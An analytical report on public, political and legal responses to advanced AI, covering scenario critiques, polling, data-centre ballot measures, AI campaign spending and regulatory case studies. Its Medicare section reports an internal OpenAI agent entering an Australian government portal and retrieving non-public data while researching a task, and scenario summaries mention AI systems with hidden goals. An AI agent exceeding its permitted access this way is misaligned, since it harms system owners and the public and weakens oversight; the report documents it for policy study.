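As an invented example, suppose that workers' pressure equals the share of them who have lost out multiplied by the share of work that still needs people. If losses keep pace with automation, pressure peaks at the halfway point (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If instead nobody loses until 80% of work is automated and then everybody does, pressure jumps to 0.2, nearly as high, then falls to zero as the last fifth is automated. Total pressure over the whole process is only about an eighth as much. On these assumptions, late losses would produce a broad but short revolt, and the outcome would depend heavily on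 whether institutions could act in that time.

An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. If voting is enough to make governments respond to people, people could protect themselves through elections long after employers stopped needing them. But Kulveit and colleagues suspect that elections work partly because governments need people for other reasons. No democracy has yet been without that need, so we can't tell from history whether elections would still work.

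### Would people accept it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, points out that both scenarios include only feedback loops that make the danger worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise. One possible result is a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has shut out.

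His historical examples include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He thinks today's displaced workers may be better at organising because many are skilled professionals. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States and might absorb the shock better.

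Part of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and revolutions and explain why each might stop working. The machine-breakers' revolts also give their argument some support, because they are good evidence that people will resist but weaker evidence that resistance will succeed. The direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges, even though employers still needed human workers at the time.

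Jedlička's argument is stronger for the years before people lose their leverage, which *Gradual Disempowerment* covers only briefly. Laws and institutions that people create in those years could be hard to undo later. He also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". Such disruption would make the future harder to predict, though not necessarily safer.

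### A plan that depends on an election

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives the public much more influence than *AI 2027* did. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at practically everything) from 2030 to 2040.

The first official response fails. In 2027 millions of AI agents are working alongside 165 million Americans, and Congress is alarmed enough to pass an AI Transparency Act. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the act changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the entire American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates have five plans to choose from:

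- Plan A: slow down through a verified international agreement
- Plan B: lead a coalition against China
- Plan C: use America's lead to make time for strong safety rules
- Plan D: race to superintelligence with light regulation
- Plan S: shut down advanced AI development worldwide

The new president chooses Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but isn't listed as a co-author, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use, which the scenario estimates would find 98.5% of them. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect, so neither has to trust the other. AI progress then continues under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it pauses at about the level of the best human experts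 to give researchers time to make the systems safe.

The paper treats the agreement as temporary. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. A country might also use its hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI, which would take more than ten years by the paper's calculation. Both are reasons to finish the safety work within a decade or two. Few scenarios cover in this much detail how long a protective response would last.

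In this story, public alarm protects society, because without it AI would not dominate the election and the president would have little reason to seek a deal. The story isn't evidence that alarm would have this effect in reality. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries' behavior is meant to be realistic. The public concern is roughly a forecast, the president's choice is a recommendation, and China's reaction is a forecast conditional on that choice.

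Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell the realistic parts from the aspirational ones. Thomas Larsen replied for the team by pointing to a supplement that separates them, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The supplement helps, but someone who reads only the main story could still mistake a hope for a prediction.

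The election is one of the more believable steps. McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, although it was not on Gallup's list of voters' top concerns when he wrote. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, so the expectation isn't confined to AI safety groups. But an election about AI could produce a mandate for any of the five plans, and an angry public might prefer confronting China or shutting AI down.

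After the election, Plan A needs political support to last. Some of it comes from trustworthy AI advisers, which help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices, and some from a "citizen's dividend" that reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035. The dividend resembles the arrangement that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people live on payments from a government that doesn't need their work. Plan A is safer only if the inspections, the AI advisers and eventually the AIs themselves keep the government honest.

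### Objections to Plan A's politics

Several critics think the story gives the president too much power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts rule on property claims, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Winning an election doesn't remove these obstacles. The plan also requires companies to publish their research. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that this would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside audits.

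The people behind Plan A mostly concede that its odds are poor. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, wrote that it "isn't likely to happen", but that a partial or badly executed version would still help. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a recommendation, though it would be a weak defence of it as a forecast. The plan's good ending is not a reason to raise estimates of society's chances.

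A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the opposite problem, that the politics might be too moderate. If voters fear AI companies and candidates compete to sound tough, the reader asked, why wouldn't the government take the companies over? The idea isn't far-fetched. The United States once banned alcohol, and Aschenbrenner had already predicted that the government would take over the leading AI project. Plan A allows for a strong response but keeps the companies in private hands, which may be harder to sustain than Plan A suggests.

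China's consent is also in doubt. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz thinks China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. In the scenario, though, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That makes China's agreement easier to believe, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which makes its agreement harder to believe. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, compares the deal with the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The reviewer thinks the case against an AI deal is no stronger than the case against a nuclear one was then, but worries about how long real nuclear agreements took.

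Once the deal is in place, the story includes less opposition to parts of it. For instance, China builds thousands of data centres in Canada in 2030, and another critic doubted that Canadian voters would allow this "no matter how good the economics are". Mowshowitz replied that this wasn't an especially hard part of the problem if the economics worked. That seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, since the plan relies on a public alarmed enough to make AI the main issue in a presidential election, and also on other voters accepting an enormous building programme.

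Job losses could cause similar trouble. The agreement caps the number of robots from 2032, but the sympathetic reviewer expects a large employment shock around 2031 and political demands for a cap even earlier. The reviewer also thinks the cap could divide the American parties, with Democrats wanting a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth.

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is meant to avoid authoritarianism but thinks its restrictions themselves violate the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander gives a partly technical answer. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could organise that secretly. The government can therefore watch data centres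 and leave people's laptops alone, at least until consumer hardware becomes much more plentiful, which the plan lists as a risk.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains how governments would see what AI developers were doing but not how they would decide what to allow. One of the plan's authors replied in the essay's discussion that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He or she added that openness, together with each side's ability to destroy the other's computing power, would still improve on the present situation. The reply is candid but does not describe the institution that would have to make the hardest decisions.

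Some critics want a stricter plan that would restrict what researchers can tell each other. In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, a member of the team replied that this would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The member also said that the team took a full shutdown seriously and that it "might even be better than Plan A". The team's choice between a shutdown and Plan A therefore depends heavily on a political judgement about which agreement would last longer.

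### Two sets of scenarios for policymakers

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five possible futures to test their policies against. For the original edition, the office and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five.

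The new edition keeps the same method but uses six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Neither social response nor domestic politics has its own axis, though public trust is one of several questions within adoption. The scenarios also leave out any British government intervention, because officials are supposed to add their own policies and see what changes.

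This makes the scenarios conditional estimates. The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention", but it is not predicting that Britain will do nothing. Among the scenarios' limitations, it notes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

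In *Slow Burn*, the scenario with the least disruption, public opposition is considerable, populist parties campaign against AI, and some organisations decide not to use it. Together with legal liability and unreliable systems, this opposition keeps adoption low. But the scenario can't describe what one of those parties would do in office in Britain.

Opposition in *Slow Burn* also affects the use of AI much more than its development, which slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and current designs. Society's responses are protective in *Augmented Growth*, where social and legal considerations help to keep humans involved in most tasks and allied countries agree on safety standards that generally prevent the worst harms. The summary of *Take-Off*, the most dangerous scenario, describes an arms race and AI systems with hidden goals but no public reaction. Readers could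 easily conclude that society's response matters only when AI is manageable, although the method never tests that idea.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in 2025. In one of them, *Plateau*, a shortage of data slows AI progress, and smaller, cheaper models spread. The scenario has two endings. In one, decentralised AI brings resilience and trust. In the other, open systems get out of control, cyberattacks multiply, and a backlash "reshapes the digital world".

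In this scenario, the failures cause the backlash. The two endings differ in whether decentralised AI stays safe, not in whether society reacts early or late to the same failures. The backlash clearly has an effect, but it is unclear from the outline whether it helps.

### What each group leaves out

The table uses the same grades as before and adds a short explanation where a grade alone would mislead. The last row covers only the outline of *Plateau*.

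| Work | Public opposition | Law and government | Norms | Labour organising | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Without effect in the end | Without effect in the end; redistribution may backfire | Without effect in the end | Without effect in the end (AI can replace strikers) | Slows regulators more than AI |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Protective, through the 2028 election | Transparency act without effect; deal with China protective | Protective, but minor | Apparently absent | Mostly without effect |
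| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Slows adoption in *Slow Burn* | British policy excluded by design; allied standards protective in *Augmented Growth* | Protective where they keep humans involved | Absent from the axes | Slows adoption |
| CFG, *Plateau* | Backlash has an effect, but its direction is unclear | Absent | Trust grows in one ending and collapses in the other | Absent | Absent |

Institutional authors seem to omit different things, although four works are a small sample and the two groups are not fully independent. Britain's AI Security Institute helped produce the government's scenarios, and CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects such as *AI 2027*. The government's scenarios cover liability, public trust and the difficulty of changing how organisations work, all of which affect how quickly people use AI. They contain much less about whether the public could stop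 or redirect the companies developing it, and they deliberately leave out the British government.

The AI safety writers do nearly the reverse, concentrating on who controls the most advanced systems and whether ordinary people will keep any power over them. They are weakest on what happens between a worried public and a national leader, where agencies, courts, local governments and ordinary delays can change or stop a policy.

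Organised labour gets little attention in either group, even though all four works appeared after Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Kulveit and colleagues explain why strikes would eventually stop working, but they don't consider what unions might win while employers still need their members.

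## How strong is public opposition to AI, and what has it stopped?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few name it as the issue that decides their vote. This gap matters for judging the scenarios because politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't lose them votes. Up to late 2026, public opposition had mainly affected where companies could build data centres and had no obvious effect on how fast they developed new models.

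### What people tell pollsters

The main recent evidence is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% said AI development in the United States is moving too fast, while 8% said too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

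*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers. About half gave the same priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In *AI 2027*, the president refuses to slow down because he wants to beat China. These answers suggest that he would get less public credit for that than he might expect.

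But people can easily tell a pollster that something is important, and they can say it about every goal on the list. Answers to more alarming questions are just as easy to give. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters called this almost certain. Anyone who firmly believed that would presumably rank AI above every other issue, but very few people rank it first.

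*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the evidence on public priorities just before the November midterms. When a *New York Times*/Siena poll let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres, which tied for 19th place. The economy came first with 22%. When Reuters/Ipsos polled people about the country rather than their vote, 3% picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today".

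These questions have the opposite weakness, since they miss everyone who would have put AI second. Campaigns gave AI more weight than respondents' rankings did. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its published messaging for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favours AI regulation, argues that a small number of voters can influence elections if they care intensely about an issue. Abortion and gun safety have influenced elections this way without being most people's top concern.

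Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. An AP-NORC poll found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Attitudes may also have hardened recently. *AI Topline* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, found "mixed views" and an awareness of both risks and benefits. Its interviews took place in October 2025, almost a year before AP-NORC's. But the two surveys also asked different questions, and a person can find AI useful and still want it to develop more slowly.

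### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for industrial projects. (Counts vary slightly. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, refers to 13 states.)

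The measures varied widely in strength. Ohio had 21 of them, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists nine places there that approved bans. Five banned data centres outright, and four banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so officials may be free to ignore the results.

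Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters across the local ballot measures opposed data centre development. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which are most likely where opponents are already organised, so the figure doesn't represent national opinion. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction, so opposition extends beyond the towns that voted.

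Voters who opposed data centres worried about water, electricity, noise and land, according to Trapnell. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a desire for local control. Fear of a machine takeover had little to do with their opposition. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. These voters could still slow AI down if they blocked enough computing power.

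Local measures against data centres haven't blocked much yet. Ruddock says that some communities rejected an existing project, while others acted before anyone had proposed one. She and the other reporters count measures, though cancelled projects or lost megawatts would better show the effect on construction. The United States has roughly 36,000 municipal and township governments, so 40 local defeats cover about one in 900. Ohio alone has more than 200 operating data centres, and technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on building more.

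State governments could do much more. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction, and the governor-elect of Texas urged the outgoing governor to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity companies, for the first time since 1996. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. Technology shares fell that week on fears of slower building (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). But Goldman's figure was a forecast about governors who had not yet taken office, and "affect" could mean a delay of a few months.

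### From opinion to constraint

Public opposition has to get through four steps before it constrains an AI company. A local campaign can get as far as a vote for an outright ban, as in the village of Granville, Ohio.

1. **Attention.** People have to care enough to act. In Ohio, data centres were a main theme of the Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers", and residents could see what had happened in neighbouring towns.
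2. **Organisation.** Somebody has to turn concern into a specific demand. A bipartisan grassroots group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Granville's ban won more than 70% of the vote.
3. **A point of veto.** The opponents need a decision that they can block. A charter is a town's basic law, and in Ohio changing it takes another public vote, so the village council can't quietly reverse the ban. The state legislature might still try to override it.
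4. **No easy substitute.** The company must be unable to get what it wants some other way. This is where Granville's campaign runs out of power. Meta has a huge AI data centre project, Prometheus, in New Albany, about 15 miles away, and a developer that Granville turns away can look at other towns or other states.

Opposition to a planned data centre in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, could fail a step earlier. Residents fighting the project, which is led by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, are well organised and have drawn plenty of attention. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, made one of his last campaign stops there and supported a local moratorium. But state universities in Michigan are generally exempt from local zoning, so the township may have no power to block the project.

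Companies are already looking for other places to put data centres. According to a headline in The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, Nvidia's answer to the backlash is to convert old telephone buildings. Elon Musk said after the election that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing", though they are less practical for now.

Statewide pauses would make it harder to move projects elsewhere, as would shortages of power and chips. If pauses covered 45% of planned capacity and companies couldn't move any of it, they would build only 55% of what they had planned while the pauses lasted. If they could move two thirds of the affected capacity, they would lose only 15% of the planned total. Goldman's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how much computing power the industry would lose.

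### Campaign money

AI campaign groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two opposing networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

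The $79 million is tiny compared with what the AI industry spends on construction, and less than the crypto industry spent on the same elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million trying to stop Brown, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

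The largest election fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the networks' total spending on primaries at $50.7 million, and this contest accounted for over 40% of it. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, which undercuts the argument that opposing regulation wins votes.

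The networks then mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". The network had reported no new donations in the previous quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

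Not all these defeats can be read as votes against AI. Democrats won by a very wide margin for many reasons, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. The industry probably lost some of its ability to frighten legislators. Hashim expects this to make strong AI laws more likely, though none had resulted by the time he wrote.

### Protests and attacks

Street protests have been small. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes three from early 2026:

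- about three dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters, protesting against its work for the military
- a march past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, which drew up to 500 people according to its organisers
- a march of 200 people on Virginia's state capital against data centres

Transformer reports that Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's office in March, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By comparison, a 2014 climate march in New York drew 400,000, according to *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* by Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo. Weinberg notes that even the big climate marches were one-day events that didn't lead to sweeping federal reform.

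The OpenAI protest came closest to changing something. The company was reportedly back in talks with the Pentagon to add safeguards to its contract, after an earlier attempt failed to reassure the public. A few dozen protesters can't take much credit for that, since tens of thousands of people were also endorsing posts about quitting ChatGPT. Many of the protesters who quit had switched to another company's AI. A boycott like this can punish one developer, but it doesn't reduce the use of AI and may speed up the developer's rivals.

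Platformer doubted that the crowd was a coalition, because the protesters had worries ranging from surveillance and water to billionaires and human extinction, and agreed on little beyond disliking OpenAI's contract. Protests can still work indirectly by getting people to vote. Weinberg cites research finding that a wave of liberal protests in a congressional district raised the Democratic candidate's vote share by 2% and cut the Republican's by 6%.

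There has also been violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses. Within two days, they arrested two more people over a shooting at the house, which had no reported connection to the first attack. PauseAI, an activist group whose online forum the first suspect had used, condemned the attack, while many people on social media cheered it. Transformer reports no resulting delay to OpenAI's work.

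### How the record compares with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes three figures for public opposition that readers can compare with events.

| | *AI 2027* | Closest real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Street protest | 10,000 in Washington, late 2026 | Up to 500, early 2026 |
| Net approval | −35 points for OpenBrain, July 2027 | −36 points for President Trump's handling of AI, September 2026 |
| Name AI as the top national problem | 20%, October 2027 | 3%, October 2026 |

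The scenario overestimated the size of the marches, unless much larger ones followed those in early 2026. In an AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved. OpenBrain's approval rating matches the 31% only by coincidence, because it measures opinion of a company rather than of an unpopular president. Still, a similar rating for a real AI company would not be surprising in this climate.

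The 20% figure isn't due for another year. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), 136 forecasters on a prediction site expected 19.3% by January 2028. That would be a large rise from 3%, but COVID went from almost nobody's top problem to the most common answer within a few months in 2020. In the scenario, the leaked memo about Agent-4 is a similar shock. The AI Futures Project invited readers in January 2026 to forecast public opinion along with AI progress, so the group treats public opinion as something that can be predicted.

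The scenario overlooks local politics, where opponents of AI have had more success. In the scenario, opponents march in Washington, answer polls and put pressure on Congress, all to influence a president who can ignore them. Real opponents have used town charters, zoning rules and elections for utility regulators to block projects without persuading anyone in Washington. By the deletion test, the marches of 2026 have had almost no effect, but the ballot measures have closed some sites to developers.

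In 2025, the *State of AI Report* predicted that local opposition to data centres would spread rapidly across the country and sway some of the 2026 elections. Before the vote, it graded the prediction as partly correct. Including that opposition in *AI 2027* might not have changed the ending, because OpenBrain's decisive work takes less than a year and uses data centres that already exist, so a ban on new ones would come too late.

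### Has the backlash started?

The May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that Americans are anxious about AI but that a real backlash hasn't begun. It defines a backlash as including "concrete demands for tangible, punitive policies". At the time, AI wasn't among voters' top 20 issues, and the labour bills in state legislatures were modest, mostly limiting how employers could use AI to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The parties also disagreed when pollsters asked about specifics.

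The essay predicts that the backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. It describes this threshold as arbitrary but bases it on recent estimates, which suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. At that rate, a two-point rise would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential election. Higher unemployment would also influence many people who still have jobs, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbours.

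Several accounts of the midterms contradict the view that the backlash is still to come. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. A ban on data centres sounds like a concrete and punitive demand, which would mean that a backlash, by the essay's definition, had started by November.

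The essay's answer is that opposition to data centres may be mostly NIMBYism, the objection to any large project near one's home. Some of the measures fit this reading. Wisconsin's applies to any development above a certain cost, and the one that failed in Harwood covered industrial projects in general. The Ohio bans single out data centres, but a town can do that because of its electricity bills, without having any view on AI. Hashim takes a middle position, that AI fed into worries about jobs, bills and corruption but didn't decide people's votes outside certain local contests.

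The disagreement matters because the two kinds of opposition would arrive at different times. Local opposition already exists and grows with construction. Opposition to job losses could be much stronger, but it might come late. The essay cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. American unemployment was a little over 4% in early 2026, so on that forecast the country would not quite reach the essay's threshold by the end of the decade.

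Weinberg also thinks that job losses could provoke a different kind of reaction from other worries, because they would hurt supporters of both parties for years. But he points out that if AI displaces workers slowly, one industry at a time, their protests may be too scattered to form a movement. In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that automation would keep unemployment high, and the government set up a commission to study the issue. Unemployment soon returned to normal.

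## How fast do laws, courts and governments adapt?

A government can respond to an AI harm only after someone notices it and tells officials. Officials then have to act, and any new rule takes time to come into force. *AI 2027* assumes in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow to matter. In several cases from 2024 to 2026, officials usually took a first step within weeks of learning about the harm, but binding new rules took about a year or longer. When an AI company's own internal agent caused the harm, most of the delay in telling the public came from the company.

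### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to "undress" others in photographs. Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports of about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors. On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission could act within weeks because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already applied to X. X added new guardrails after the outcry.

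The ban took longer, even though the EU was already revising the AI Act, its main AI law. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to make the act easier for companies to follow, but they didn't include a ban on nudification. The EU's national governments and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and the ban began to apply on December 2, about eleven months after the images spread.

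This was fast by EU standards. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If the Grok scandal had come a year later, legislators would probably have had to start a new bill instead of adding a clause to one already in progress.

The eleven-month figure also depends on the starting date. In 2019 an app called DeepNude was already making fake nude images from photographs of women, so some victims waited about seven years for this ban. By 2026 the harm was much larger, and it came from a famous product that any journalist could test.

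The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers two kinds of AI system. Companies may not sell or release a system intended to make such images. They also may not release a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

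But the regulation still lets developers build a model that can make the images. That is sensible because the harm mostly happens when customers use a product. A similar rule for dangerous AI agents would not cover any damage an agent did before release, either inside its developer's own systems or from them.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI offered chatbots that played fictional characters and companions. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become deeply attached to one of them died by suicide. His mother sued the company in October 2024, and other families later sued too. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation that December.

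In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the mother's case go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. That protection would have made such cases much harder to win. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which took effect the following January. In November 2025, 13 months after the first suit and 21 months after the boy's death, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

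Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several others. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The timing doesn't show that the suits caused the bankruptcy, since a company with an expensive product can fail for many other reasons.

The threat of liability probably helped to change the product well before any jury reached a verdict. But a settlement creates no precedent, so the case left open how far an AI company is responsible for what its chatbots say. Lawsuits also have limited power to deter a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt it, its shareholders lose nothing more if the damages are ten times larger.

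### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament:

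- **June 19:** the agent enters the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review covering billions of evaluation and training runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11:** the agency's staff find the email about 36 hours later.
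- **September 15:** they confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
- **September 19:** the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn about it.

On September 24, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the OpenAI breach of Australia's healthcare system. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he also announced a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether existing laws were adequate.

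The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Nobody in the Australian government knew for the first 83 days, and for roughly the last four weeks of that period OpenAI had the incident on record but hadn't reported it. The government spent most of the other 14 days passing the news from one office to another. A legal duty to report within, say, three days might have removed most of those four weeks, but a faster parliament could not have shortened the delay.

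The direct harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. The government reacted strongly anyway, and by November 10 it had accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review.

That review, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, came from the prime minister's own department (PM&C). It calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures were good for deliberate attacks by hackers but did not suit an accident caused by a company's AI. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was really new.

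Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plan for a new AI safety regulator, which could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. This might close a gap in the criminal law. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

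Most of this has been promised but not yet done. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials are asked to "consider" mandatory reporting, but the recommendations don't create a duty or set a start date. The government intends to legislate in 2027, six to eighteen months after the breach.

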